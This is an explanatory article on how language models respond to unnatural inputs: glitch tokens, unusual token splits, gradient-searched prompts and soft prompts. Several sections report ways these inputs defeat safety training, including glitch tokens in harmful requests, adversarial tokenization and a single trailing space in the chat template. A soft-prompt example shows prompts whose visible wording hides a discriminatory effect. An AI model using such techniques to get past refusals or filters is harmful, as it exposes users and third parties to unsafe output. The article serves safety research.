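# How language models respond to inputs unlike natural text

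## Text, tokens and vectors: what lies outside natural text

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents run on such models, which developers train and test mostly on text that people wrote or could have written. But the network computes with lists of numbers, and it will produce an output for any list of the right length, including lists that come from scrambled words, from fragments that hardly occur in any document, or from no text at all. Researchers feed models such inputs on purpose to find out what a model has learned, to improve its performance on a task, or to test whether they can make it give answers that its developers trained it to refuse. For each kind of strange input, it matters what the model does, whether it still refuses harmful requests, and whether a filter or monitor can detect anything unusual.

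### From a sentence to a prediction

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) uses the unfinished sentence "So long and thanks for" to show how a model works. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, fixed units that are often a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with its number in the model's vocabulary. In the textbook's chapter *Transformers*, "thanks" is number 5 and "for" is number 4000. Real tokenizers can split a single word into several tokens. In OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, "tiktoken is great!" becomes six numbers: 83, 1609, 5963, 374, 2294 and 0. The first three represent the unusual word "tiktoken".

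The model then looks up each token's number in a table with one row per token. Row 5 holds the embedding of "thanks", which is a vector (a list of numbers) that the model learned during training. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 50,257 tokens with 768 numbers in each embedding. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024, has about 128,000 tokens with 16,384 numbers in each.

After the lookup, the model works only with vectors. A stack of layers transforms them, mixing in information from earlier positions, until the last position holds a vector h that sums up the text so far. The model multiplies h with the embedding e of every token in the vocabulary to get a score for each, and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

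P(token t | text so far) = exp(h · e_t) / Σ_s exp(h · e_s)

Some models learn a separate table for this last step. In the textbook's illustration, "all" has a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

### Three ways to leave natural text

An input is off natural text when it lies far from anything in human writing, which can happen in three ways in the steps above. First, the wording can be odd. For example, "for long thanks and so" contains only common tokens, but in an order that nobody writes. Second, the tokens can be odd, either because they hardly ever occurred in the training text or because they split a familiar word in an unfamiliar way. If "thanks" is split into six single letters, it looks the same on a screen but gives the model six different rows of the table. Third, the vectors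 can be odd. Anyone with a copy of the model can skip the lookup and insert a vector that belongs to no token; a soft prompt is a short learned sequence of such vectors. A customer of an ordinary chat service cannot do this, because the service accepts only text and does the lookup itself.

People use almost none of the possible strings of tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible strings of 20 tokens. Dolma, an open collection of English text for training models, contains three trillion tokens, so it holds at most three trillion different 20-token strings, or three in every 10^88 possible ones. Even most pairs of words go unused. According to the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words and use a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows 844 million different pairs. At most about one in a thousand of those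 pairs can occur in the works. Vectors that match no token can't be counted this way because their values vary continuously.

*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to vectors that lie between two tokens. The researchers blended the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" in varying proportions and placed the blend in questions to Llama 3 8B and other open models. As the share of banana grew, Llama's answer to whether the blend was red changed gradually from "yes" to "no", while its answer to whether it was a fruit stayed "yes". Several models gave green as the colour of the middle blends, which Marro and colleagues interpret as knowledge of a fruit between the two. The answer could simply reflect that many apples and all unripe bananas are green. In another experiment, the researchers scaled down the weight of four repeated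 "apple" tokens inside the model's attention step, which no text can do, and the model's count of the apples passed through three, two and one.

By contrast, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* that a model's behaviour between token embeddings is jagged and hard to make sense of, because the embeddings are sparse in an enormous space and training never touches the space between them. They offer this as a possible reason why soft prompts are hard to interpret, but did not test it directly. The two views may concern different parts of the space. A mixture of the embeddings for two fruits lies on a line between related words, while a learned vector can end up far from every word.

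### The manifold picture and its measurable stand-ins

Researchers often call strange inputs "off-manifold". A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up and has the same number of dimensions everywhere. The surface of a globe, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. The idea is that natural inputs lie on a thin, smooth surface inside the huge space of possible inputs, and strange ones lie off it. This is helpful as a loose picture, but it does not seem to be literally true, at least for token embeddings.

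Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on four open models. On a smooth surface with k dimensions, the number of tokens within a distance r of a given token should grow roughly as r^k, so a plot of the logarithm of that number against the logarithm of r should be a straight line with slope k. They rejected the hypothesis at tokens where the slope changed by more than chance would explain. There were 68 such tokens in GPT-2, 54 in Pythia 6.9B, 40 in Mistral 7B and 33 in Llemma 7B, or about one token in a thousand. Even one real change in slope is enough to rule out a manifold, though, and the estimated dimension also varied far too much from token to token. At short distances, a quarter of GPT-2's tokens had an estimate of 20 or less and another quarter had 531 or more.

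Robinson and colleagues acknowledge the test's limits. A rejection can mean that the surface has a kink or that it curves more sharply than they assumed, and they set that assumption by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. A failure to reject is uninformative, so it does not show that a token is regular. They also argue mathematically that prompts containing irregular tokens should produce less stable answers, but they left testing this to others.

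Later work has kept weaker versions of the manifold idea. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes a smooth surface only within small neighbourhoods of related tokens. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, studies the vectors inside the model's layers rather than those in the embedding table. In six models that are small by current standards (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters), these vectors were consistent with a smooth surface that takes up 1–3% of the available dimensions. Neither paper defines a boundary around natural text that could be used to check whether an input falls inside it.

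So in practice researchers measure stand-ins. The most common is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of n tokens w_1 to w_n it is

perplexity = P(w_1 … w_n)^(−1/n) = exp( −(1/n) Σ_i log P(w_i | w_1 … w_(i−1)) )

*N-gram Language Models* explains perplexity with a language whose only words are red, blue and green. If a model gives each word a probability of one third, every text has a perplexity of 3, the number of equally likely choices at each step. If the model gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, "red red red red blue" has a probability of 0.8^4 × 0.1 = 0.04096 and a perplexity of 1.89. A text of only "green" is improbable under that second model and has a perplexity of 10, more than the number of words in the language. Perplexity also gives a rough estimate of how few of the possible strings people use. If ordinary writing has a perplexity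 of about 20, about 20^20, or 10^26, of the 10^100 possible strings of 20 tokens are plausible.

Perplexity depends on the model that computes it and on how the tokenizer cuts the text, so values from models with different tokenizers are hard to compare. It is also undefined for a vector that matches no token. For those, Patel and colleagues use the distance to the nearest token embedding. They square it and average over the L vectors v_i of a prompt:

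distance = (1/L) Σ_i min_t ‖e_t − v_i‖²

This is zero for every string of real tokens, gibberish included, so it detects odd vectors and is blind to odd wording.

A third stand-in is unusual internal activations, which are the numbers a model's layers produce on the way to an output. A researcher records the activations for ordinary text and checks how much those for a new input differ. The method works for both words and vectors. Its weaknesses are that someone has to choose the ordinary text and that a harmless input on a rare subject may also look unusual.

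### How a search finds an optimised prompt

An optimised prompt is a token string that a machine search has found to produce a chosen output. Nobody would find a useful string among 10^100 by chance. Most such searches derive from the one in *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which was designed to find out what two language models of the time, BERT and RoBERTa, had learned about things like the tone of film reviews.

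Trying every replacement for every token would be hopelessly slow: for 20 positions and 100,000 tokens, a single round takes two million runs of the model. The search uses the gradient as a shortcut. The gradient is a vector that gives, for one position in the prompt, the direction in which a small change to the embedding would most increase the probability of the chosen output. Multiplying it with every embedding in the table ranks all possible replacements at once, for about the cost of running the model forwards and backwards a single time:

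estimated gain from token w = e_w · ∇ log P(chosen output | prompt)

In an invented example, a model's embeddings have only two numbers. The prompt is "Dinner tonight:" followed by one free slot, and the target output is "fish". The gradient at the slot is (2, 1). The token "Clone", with embedding (1.0, 0.9), scores 2.9. "Gill", at (0.9, 0.4), scores 2.2, "grilled", at (0.5, 0.8), scores 1.8, and "tax", at (−0.6, 0.2), scores −1.0. The search drops "tax" and runs the model on the other three. "Fish" gets a probability of 0.05 after "Clone", 0.30 after "gill" and 0.22 after "grilled", so the search keeps "gill". The gradient ranked "Clone" too high because it describes the effect of small changes to the embedding, and replacing a token is a large change. The search therefore has to check its shortlist by running the model. With more slots, it would move to the next one and repeat the process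 until the result stopped improving.

The example also suggests why the results are usually unreadable. "Dinner tonight: grilled" is better English, but the search scores strings only by how probable they make "fish". Readable strings are a tiny fraction of all strings, so a search that ignores readability is unlikely to find one.

In the best prompt that Shin and colleagues found for RoBERTa, the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" followed a film review, and the model then filled in a word that stood for a good or bad verdict. It judged 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with the handwritten phrase "this movie was". The search had some advantage in this comparison, because it learned from labelled reviews and an automatic procedure also picked the words that counted as verdicts. But the nonsense clearly didn't reduce accuracy, and three of its five words could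 easily appear in a film review.

### Safety training and three explanations

Developers build a chat model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token across a large collection of web pages, books and code. Further training on requests paired with good responses teaches it to follow instructions. Safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended, typically using judgements by people or other AI models about which answers are better. If safety training fails on strange input, there are three candidate explanations, which lead to different predictions.

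One explanation is "mismatched generalization", which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken*, a study of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, as a reason safety training sometimes fails. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to follow requests in areas where it has not learned to refuse them. If this is right, a model should handle strange input competently but refuse less often, and safety training on the same kind of input should bring refusals back to their usual rate. The hypothesis fits best when pretraining included that kind of input. It applies less obviously to machine-made gibberish, or to vectors that no token has, because pretraining did not cover those either.

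The input may instead carry real meaning that the model picks up, even though it looks like nonsense to people. The film words in RoBERTa's prompt suggest this, as does the blend of apples and bananas that a model treats as a fruit. If so, an odd input should affect different models in much the same way, and someone who studied it should be able to work out roughly what it means. A second model could also read it, which would help with monitoring.

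The remaining possibility is that strange inputs exploit quirks of one particular model. If so, they should be fragile and fail on other models, even similar ones. Robinson and colleagues found a related pattern in the embeddings. Llemma 7B and Mistral 7B have identical sets of tokens, but the irregular tokens differ markedly between them, so the irregularities depend on how each model was trained rather than on the vocabulary.

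A single input can fit more than one of these explanations. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used a later version of the token search to make open models produce chosen sentences, many of them harmless, such as the opening line of a Wikipedia article. The prompts often contained words related to the target sentence, as the meaning explanation predicts. But removing a single token cut their success rate to below 20%, which is hard to explain if the model simply understands the prompt as a message.

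## Rarely trained tokens and unusual ways of splitting text

A model learns what a token means only from training text that contains it, and some tokens rarely appear there. Their embeddings stay close to meaningless, so the model may misread them, replace them with other words or produce nonsense. Researchers call these glitch tokens. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space, from the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share.

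### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) came across these unusual tokens by accident while grouping the embeddings of GPT models into clusters of related tokens. To see what each cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest to its centre. The same few strings kept appearing, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". In GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, many of these lay close to the average of all the embeddings. They found no explanation online, so they asked ChatGPT, which repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182".

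They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, and gave ChatGPT the few thousand that GPT-3 got wrong. This left 374 tokens that ChatGPT also got wrong. About 241 were fragments of familiar words, which ChatGPT completed, such as "ysics", which came back as "physics". The other 133 or so had stranger effects. GPT-3 replied that it couldn't hear the user, spelled out unrelated words, or produced insults and lines like "You are a banana." Its answers sometimes changed from one run to the next, even at a setting that should always give the same output. By 14 February 2023 ChatGPT no longer behaved this way, but GPT-3 still did.

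### Why a vocabulary contains tokens the model never learned

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text. Most use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. A string therefore gets its own token if it is common in the tokenizer's text, whether or not it appears in the model's training text.

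Readers commenting on the post *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation* traced several of the strings to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards one comment at a time. SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan are usernames of prolific counters. Their names apparently appeared often enough to become tokens, but comments that contain only a number are obvious candidates for removal from training text. One reader suggested that ChatGPT reads some of the names as numbers because numbers always surrounded them. That would explain "182", but only if some of the counting threads stayed in the training text.

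Byte-pair encoding also keeps the intermediate tokens it creates while building longer ones. It had to build " TheNitrome" (token 42,089) before " TheNitromeFan" (42,090), and the shorter token stays in the vocabulary although almost nobody writes it alone. Sometimes a single file is enough to add tokens to the vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) examined the public tokenizer data of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, and traced several Swiss German tokens to one list of solutions for a word game.

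### How to detect them, and how many there are

If a token is absent from a batch of training text, that batch gives the model no reason to change the token's input embedding. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step so that they don't grow too large. For an absent token, the shrinking is all that happens:

e_t after n steps = (1 − ηλ)^n · e_t at the start

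Here η is the size of a training step and λ is the strength of the decay. If ηλ were 0.00001, for example, an embedding would keep only 5% of its original length after 300,000 steps. An unusually short embedding therefore suggests that the token rarely appeared in training.

Land and Bartolo used this length (the norm) to rank the tokens of most of the open models they studied. The norm doesn't work when a model uses the same table for input and output, because every training step also pushes the absent tokens away from the model's predictions. These pushes are all in much the same direction, so for these models Land and Bartolo measured the angle between each embedding and the average of some tokens known to be unused. They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with repetitive prompts that should make a model likely to produce the token again. They counted a token as confirmed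 to be rarely trained if its probability stayed below 1%. In OLMo, a model with public training data, testing the whole vocabulary confirmed 191 tokens, and testing only the most suspicious 2% found 175 of them.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 0.06% |
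| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

GPT-NeoX probably has so few glitch tokens because its developers built the tokenizer from the same data they used to train the model. GPT-J inherited its tokenizer from GPT-2 but was trained on different text. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, so the problem comes from a model's training data rather than from the string itself.

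Other researchers test behaviour directly. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked seven models, including GPT-4, to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and give its length. They counted a token as a glitch if a model failed any of these tasks, and found 7,895 such tokens. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) searches for tokens that make the model's next prediction most uncertain, so it doesn't rely on a pattern in the embeddings that may differ between models.

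The problem persists in models newer than those in the table. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, described an exploration that exposed glitch tokens in both models just by asking them to repeat a string. The models sometimes took " Nameeee" for an emoji and sometimes for a mathematical expression. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite user reports of similar faults in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also ran the repetition, spelling and length tests on every token of ten open models, and found that between 11.9% and 19.5% of each vocabulary failed at least one test.

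These totals are far higher than Land and Bartolo's. Llama 3.1 8B has 22,026 glitch tokens by this definition, about forty times the number they confirmed in Llama 3 8B. Most of these tokens are probably not rarely trained. A model receives tokens rather than letters, so it can handle a word well and still misspell it or miscount its characters. Tokens that failed only the length test made up 15–29% of the totals, so that test explains only part of the difference. Land and Bartolo also used a strict threshold of 1%. The repair results below therefore concern a much broader group than tokens like " SolidGoldMagikarp".

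### Repair by splitting the token

Tang and colleagues' method replaces a glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell the same text, and leaves the model unchanged. For example, "fortawesome" is a single glitch token, and a model asked about it described a game about building forts. The model correctly described a library of icons when asked about "fort awesome", which consists of ordinary tokens. The method gives the model ordinary tokens without adding the space.

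Deleting the merge that creates a glitch token can repair it, but can also break normal tokens, because longer tokens often depend on the same merge. In a Qwen model, for instance, removing "rastructure" also removed "Infrastructure". In Llama 3.1 8B, deleting merges repaired 36.8% of glitch tokens but broke 9.7% of normal ones, and the overall share of glitch tokens rose. Tang and colleagues therefore look for a replacement for each glitch token among all sequences of normal tokens that spell the same string. They test up to eight promising candidates, confirm the best one with new prompts and store it in a table. When the glitch token appears in an input, the program replaces it with the stored sequence.

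This repaired 85.1% of glitch tokens on average and cut their share of the vocabulary from 14.88% to 2.27%. Normal tokens did not get worse, because the program does not change them. The method chooses replacements by how well they work on repetition, spelling and length tasks, so those tasks are an easy test of it. On questions about named things, exact copying and code completion, accuracy on inputs with glitch tokens rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, which still leaves about a third of the answers wrong.

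The repair also affected refusals. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model. The models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them before the repair and 6.1% after it. The text was identical both times, so the difference comes from the tokens. An earlier paper by much the same group, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), reports a drop from 96.36% to 2.87% after editing the glitch tokens' embeddings. The two starting rates differ too much to show how often glitch tokens defeat refusals in general. That must depend heavily on the models and on how the tokens are used.

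That paper also found that the effect carries over to models with other tokenizers. This is hard to explain by untrained embeddings alone, because a string that is one rare token in one vocabulary usually splits into several common ones in another. Some of the effect may come simply from the strange string in the request. Rarely trained tokens also appear in some optimised prompts.

### Ordinary words in unusual pieces

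The repair relies on models being able to read a word in pieces they have never seen it in. A standard tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, but the vocabulary usually allows many other splits. Take " cat", with the space written as an underscore. Normally it is one token, _cat. Since there are three places to cut its four characters, there are up to 2³ = 8 splits:

- one token: _cat
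- two tokens: _ + cat, _c + at, _ca + t
- three tokens: _ + c + at, _ + ca + t, _c + a + t
- four tokens: _ + c + a + t

Only the first of these occurs in ordinary training text, and the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three chat models questions from 20 benchmarks, with the text split into tokens either at random or as single characters. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance with random splits and 90.8% with single characters. Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%. These averages overstate how well OLMo coped, since guessing earns some marks on multiple-choice tests. On an easy science test where most questions have four options, OLMo fell from 85.4% to 36.4% with single characters, not far above chance.

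The unusual split worked better for some tasks. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits of long numbers from the right, as people do with commas, Llama's accuracy at addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Cutting words into characters also helped the model count letters.

Models seem to treat oddly split words as misspellings. Zheng and colleagues showed two versions of Llama a misspelled word and the correctly spelled word in an odd split, then asked which contained the mistake. Both did about as well as chance, although both could repeat over 90% of oddly split words correctly. The version that had only been pretrained continued oddly split text in the same apparent style, and similar models produced sentences like "I aam glade tio hear". Models trained further on instructions and responses answered in normal English because they had learned that an answer need not imitate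 the question.

This robustness is weaker outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages and found that random splits reduced the performance of Llama 3.1 8B by 23.7%, about twice the loss that Zheng and colleagues measured for it in English, though on different tests. The loss was 11.4% for Qwen3 8B and 9.9% for Gemma 3 12B. Losses were largest in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. Further training on varied splits reduced the losses, and training on English alone also helped in other languages.

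A filter that reads text can't detect an unusual split, because the characters are the same as in the normal version. If the filter is a language model, it runs the text through its own tokenizer and gets the standard split, so the perplexity it computes doesn't change either. The program that passes token numbers to the model can detect the unusual split by turning the numbers back into text, splitting that text again and comparing the results. The risk arises where outsiders can supply token numbers directly. An ordinary chat service accepts only text, so it doesn't need this check.

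Ghosh and Jyothi cite *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025), which showed that a harmful request can get past safety training when it is split into tokens in a deliberately chosen way, although so far only in English.

### One extra space

A single space is a more ordinary token than any of these glitch tokens, but it can still change whether a model refuses a request. Before a chat model receives a user's message, a program inserts the message into a template. The template adds instructions and labels, ending with a label for the assistant's turn. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) report in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* that they accidentally left a space after that last label, and the open model Vicuna began answering harmful requests. They then tested 100 such requests on several models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table gives the results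 for the models with 6 to 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Harmful answers, normal template | Harmful answers, extra space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco 7B | 36% | 100% |
| Llama 7B | 1% | 92% |
| Falcon 7B | 73% | 84% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% |
| MPT 7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% |

Falcon rarely refused even without the space, and MPT barely changed, so only five of the nine models showed a large effect. The effect also appeared in a larger model, Qwen2 72B, which went from 0% to 37%. Lin and colleagues counted every answer without a typical refusal phrase as harmful, which agreed with their own reading in 74 of 80 cases. The space had no such effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-3.5 Turbo, but some other single characters did.

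Their explanation starts with byte-pair encoding, which attaches most spaces to the following word, so a space on its own is rare in tokenized text and occurs in particular places. In 10,000 samples of web text, a number followed the lone space at least 96% of the time with five of the six tokenizers they compared. A model that sees a lone space at the start of its answer may therefore begin a numbered list, which is not how refusals start. Vicuna, Guanaco and Mistral did switch to opening with a number in most cases. Llama 7B and ChatGLM did not, even though Llama 7B's harmful answers rose by 91 points. The explanation therefore seems right for some models and incomplete for others.

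Llama 2 uses the same tokenizer as Vicuna, so the tokenizer can't explain why Llama 2 was protected. Llama 2 normally begins its answers with a space, and Lin and colleagues suspected that this had made it used to the extra space. To test this, they trained two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 instruction examples, adding a space token in front for one copy. When the template included the extra space, the copy trained with the space token gave harmful answers to 23% of the requests, and the other copy did so for 99%.

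A filter on users' messages would miss the space, because the space comes after the message. A chat service controls its own template, so the main risks are that a developer makes the same mistake as Lin and colleagues or that a service lets customers write the start of the model's reply.

### Do skills outlast refusals?

The most direct evidence that they do comes from Mistral 7B. With the extra space, it did only slightly worse on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while its harmful answers nearly tripled. Wei and colleagues' "mismatched generalization" predicts this, but the result covers only one skill in one model.

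The available comparison of how unusual splits affect skills and refusals is unfair, because Zheng and colleagues measured skills on random splits, whereas Geh and colleagues searched for splits that would break refusals. A similar search might also find splits that badly harm arithmetic. To compare the effects fairly, someone would have to measure skills and refusals on the same splits.

Glitch tokens damage both a model's skills and its refusals. A model that misreads "fortawesome" still understands the rest of the prompt, though. When Tang and colleagues repaired a glitch token, accuracy on questions about the neighbouring words changed by at most 0.2 points, so the token had hardly affected how the model read them. A model can therefore still read a harmful request with a glitch token in the middle.

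Refusals may also be fragile for a reason largely unrelated to how widely safety training generalises. The first few words of a response often determine whether a model refuses, so anything that changes them can change the whole answer, while a maths solution can recover from a poor start. Zheng and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With random splits, Llama kept 90.3% of its performance when it could write out an answer and 85.6% when it had to pick an option immediately, and the other two models showed the same pattern. The retrained Vicuna's results fit either explanation, since it had practised both the unfamiliar format and the openings used with it. It remained vulnerable to other punctuation marks, so it probably learned more about spaces than about refusing.

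## Learned soft prompts and the words nearest to them

A training procedure directly sets the numbers in a soft prompt's vectors, so these vectors, unlike glitch tokens, have no rows in the model's embedding table. People usually train soft prompts to make a model better at a task, such as sorting news articles, without changing the model itself. The result is a small file of numbers that changes what the model does but that nobody can read as text.

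### How prompt tuning works

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, described the standard method. It needs a set of examples with correct answers, such as film reviews and their verdicts. A program puts a few vectors in front of the embeddings of each review, runs the model and checks how probable the correct verdict was. It then uses the gradient to adjust the vectors slightly, and repeats this thousands of times. The model stays frozen, so the vectors v_1 to v_L are the only numbers that change. For N examples, each with an input x and a correct answer y, training minimises

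loss(v) = −(1/N) Σ_(x,y) log P(y | v_1 … v_L, x)

Prompt tuning can follow the gradient in small steps, unlike the search for an optimised token prompt. This matters because good token prompts are hard to find. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best token prompt of limited length for a given model and task is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

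Soft prompts are tiny compared with the models they steer. For the largest version of Google's T5 model, which has 11 billion parameters, five vectors contain 20,480 numbers. With 100 vectors, that model did as well on a set of eight language tasks as a copy with all its parameters retrained, and even a single vector gave strong results. Smaller versions of T5 did worse with soft prompts than with full retraining.

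Lester and colleagues also compared three starting points for the vectors: random numbers, the embeddings of common words, and the embeddings of the possible answers. When they started from the answers, the tokens nearest to the trained vectors were typically still those answers. With the other two, they could not make sense of the nearest tokens.

### Projection: looking up the nearest token

Looking up the nearest tokens is called projection. It replaces each vector of a soft prompt with the token whose embedding is closest to it:

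projection(v_i) = the token t with the smallest ‖e_t − v_i‖

The invented embeddings in the "Dinner tonight" example place "gill" at (0.9, 0.4), "grilled" at (0.5, 0.8), "Clone" at (1.0, 0.9) and "tax" at (−0.6, 0.2). If prompt tuning produces the vector (0.7, 0.5), its squared distance is 0.05 to "gill", 0.13 to "grilled", 0.25 to "Clone" and 1.78 to "tax", so it projects to "gill". The vector (1.2, 0.1) also projects to "gill", but its squared distance from the first vector is 0.41, so the first vector is closer to "grilled" than to the second vector. Two quite different inputs can therefore project to the same word.

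The result also depends on what "closest" means. Some researchers choose the token with the highest dot product rather than the shortest distance, which favours tokens with long embeddings. By that measure, the vector (0.7, 0.5) projects to "Clone", which has a dot product of 1.15, compared with 0.83 for "gill".

Projecting real soft prompts to their nearest words usually gives gibberish. Patel and colleagues trained soft prompts of 100 vectors for yes/no questions on a small T5 model. These projected to a jumble of mostly Romanian words, with "yes" repeated many times. The repeated "yes" may reflect the task, but the other words don't help interpret the prompt. They also note that a model given the projected words instead of the vectors loses all the improvement from prompt tuning.

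### Prompts that project to the wrong text

Gibberish at least warns the reader that projection has failed. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that a soft prompt can also project to clear English that has nothing to do with its effect. They trained soft prompts for one task while pulling them towards an unrelated text. To do this, they added a term to the loss:

loss′(v) = loss(v) + γ · (1/L) Σ_i ‖v_i − e_(t_i)‖²

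Here t_1 to t_L are the tokens of the unrelated text, and γ sets how strongly the soft prompt is pulled toward them. At γ = 0 this is ordinary prompt tuning, and a very large γ would turn the soft prompt into the text itself. Khashabi and colleagues mostly used γ = 0.01.

They ran the experiment on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, with five classification tasks. The 62 unrelated texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random passages from a large text collection, including some computer code. For each text, they also trained a soft prompt of the same length without the pull. The last column of the table gives the overlap between the projected words and the chosen text, where 100% is a perfect match.

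| Task | Accuracy without pull | Accuracy with pull | Match with unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two verdicts | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five verdicts | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Opinion or fact | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

Pulling the soft prompts toward a chosen text lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. One prompt sorted 89.2% of news articles correctly, even though its nearest words exactly matched an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another prompt's nearest words formed a line of code, and it judged film reviews about as well as an unconstrained prompt. When the nearest words almost matched the chosen text, the wrong word sometimes hinted at the real task. In two of the published examples for the five-verdict task, that word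 was "terrible", one of the verdicts.

Pulling a soft prompt towards a correct description of its task worked no better than pulling it towards an unrelated text. Relative to unconstrained prompts, accuracy fell by an average of 1.6% with the correct descriptions and about 1.4% with the unrelated texts. If nearness to meaningful words helped the model, the correct descriptions should have done better.

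Length mattered more than the choice of text. With only four tokens, the match fell below 60%, probably because so few vectors leave little room to satisfy both goals. With about 14 tokens or more, the match was nearly perfect and the loss of accuracy was small. The loss was also smaller in larger models. On film reviews with two verdicts, the relative loss was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and 0.2% for the largest (1.5 billion). All of these models are very small by current standards, so the trend suggests, but doesn't prove, that the effect occurs in today's models.

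Khashabi and colleagues explain the result in two steps. Infinitely many vectors project to each token, as the two vectors for "gill" illustrate, so a given text corresponds to a region of possible soft prompts. Because a soft prompt enters before the first layer, every layer can then turn small differences within that region into large differences in the output.

The words nearest to a soft prompt's vectors can describe one task while the vectors make the model do another. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications. The company shows customers the harmless description that the prompt projects to, but the prompt discriminates against a minority group. Customers who test it on a few applications may not notice the discrimination. This example is hypothetical. Khashabi and colleagues deliberately trained their prompts to project to misleading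 descriptions, so their experiments do not suggest that ordinary prompt tuning produces such descriptions by accident.

### Where soft prompts lie

In *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language. They conclude that comparing soft prompts with text may be misleading, and that someone could use prompts nobody can interpret to manipulate a deployed model.

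This is compatible with Khashabi and colleagues' results, in which soft prompts worked well while staying close enough to ordinary text for projection to recover nearly every word. Ordinary prompt tuning does nothing to keep the vectors near real tokens, so they drift away. The drift doesn't seem to be necessary for good performance, because a small penalty for distance reduces accuracy only slightly.

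### What a soft prompt can and cannot make a model do

A vector can take infinitely many values, so a soft prompt could in principle have far more effects than a token prompt of the same length. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, found some evidence of this in LLaMA 7B, an early open model. The model produced 24,426 different continuations when started from each of its 32,000 tokens in turn. By varying a single input vector, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations in a non-exhaustive search.

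They also proved a limit, which comes from the model's attention step. At each position, this step takes a weighted average of information from the other positions, with weights that add up to one. A soft prompt adds new positions, which take some of the weight. If position i gave the weight A_ij to position j before, and now gives the weight a to a prompt of one vector, then

new weight on j = (1 − a) · A_ij

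new output at i = a · c + (1 − a) · old output at i

where c is a fixed vector that depends only on the prompt. Suppose a word gives 60% of its attention to "salad" and 40% to "plate". If the soft prompt takes half of the total, they get 30% and 20%. "Salad" still gets one and a half times as much as "plate", and no soft prompt can change that ratio. It can only push the output of the step in a fixed direction.

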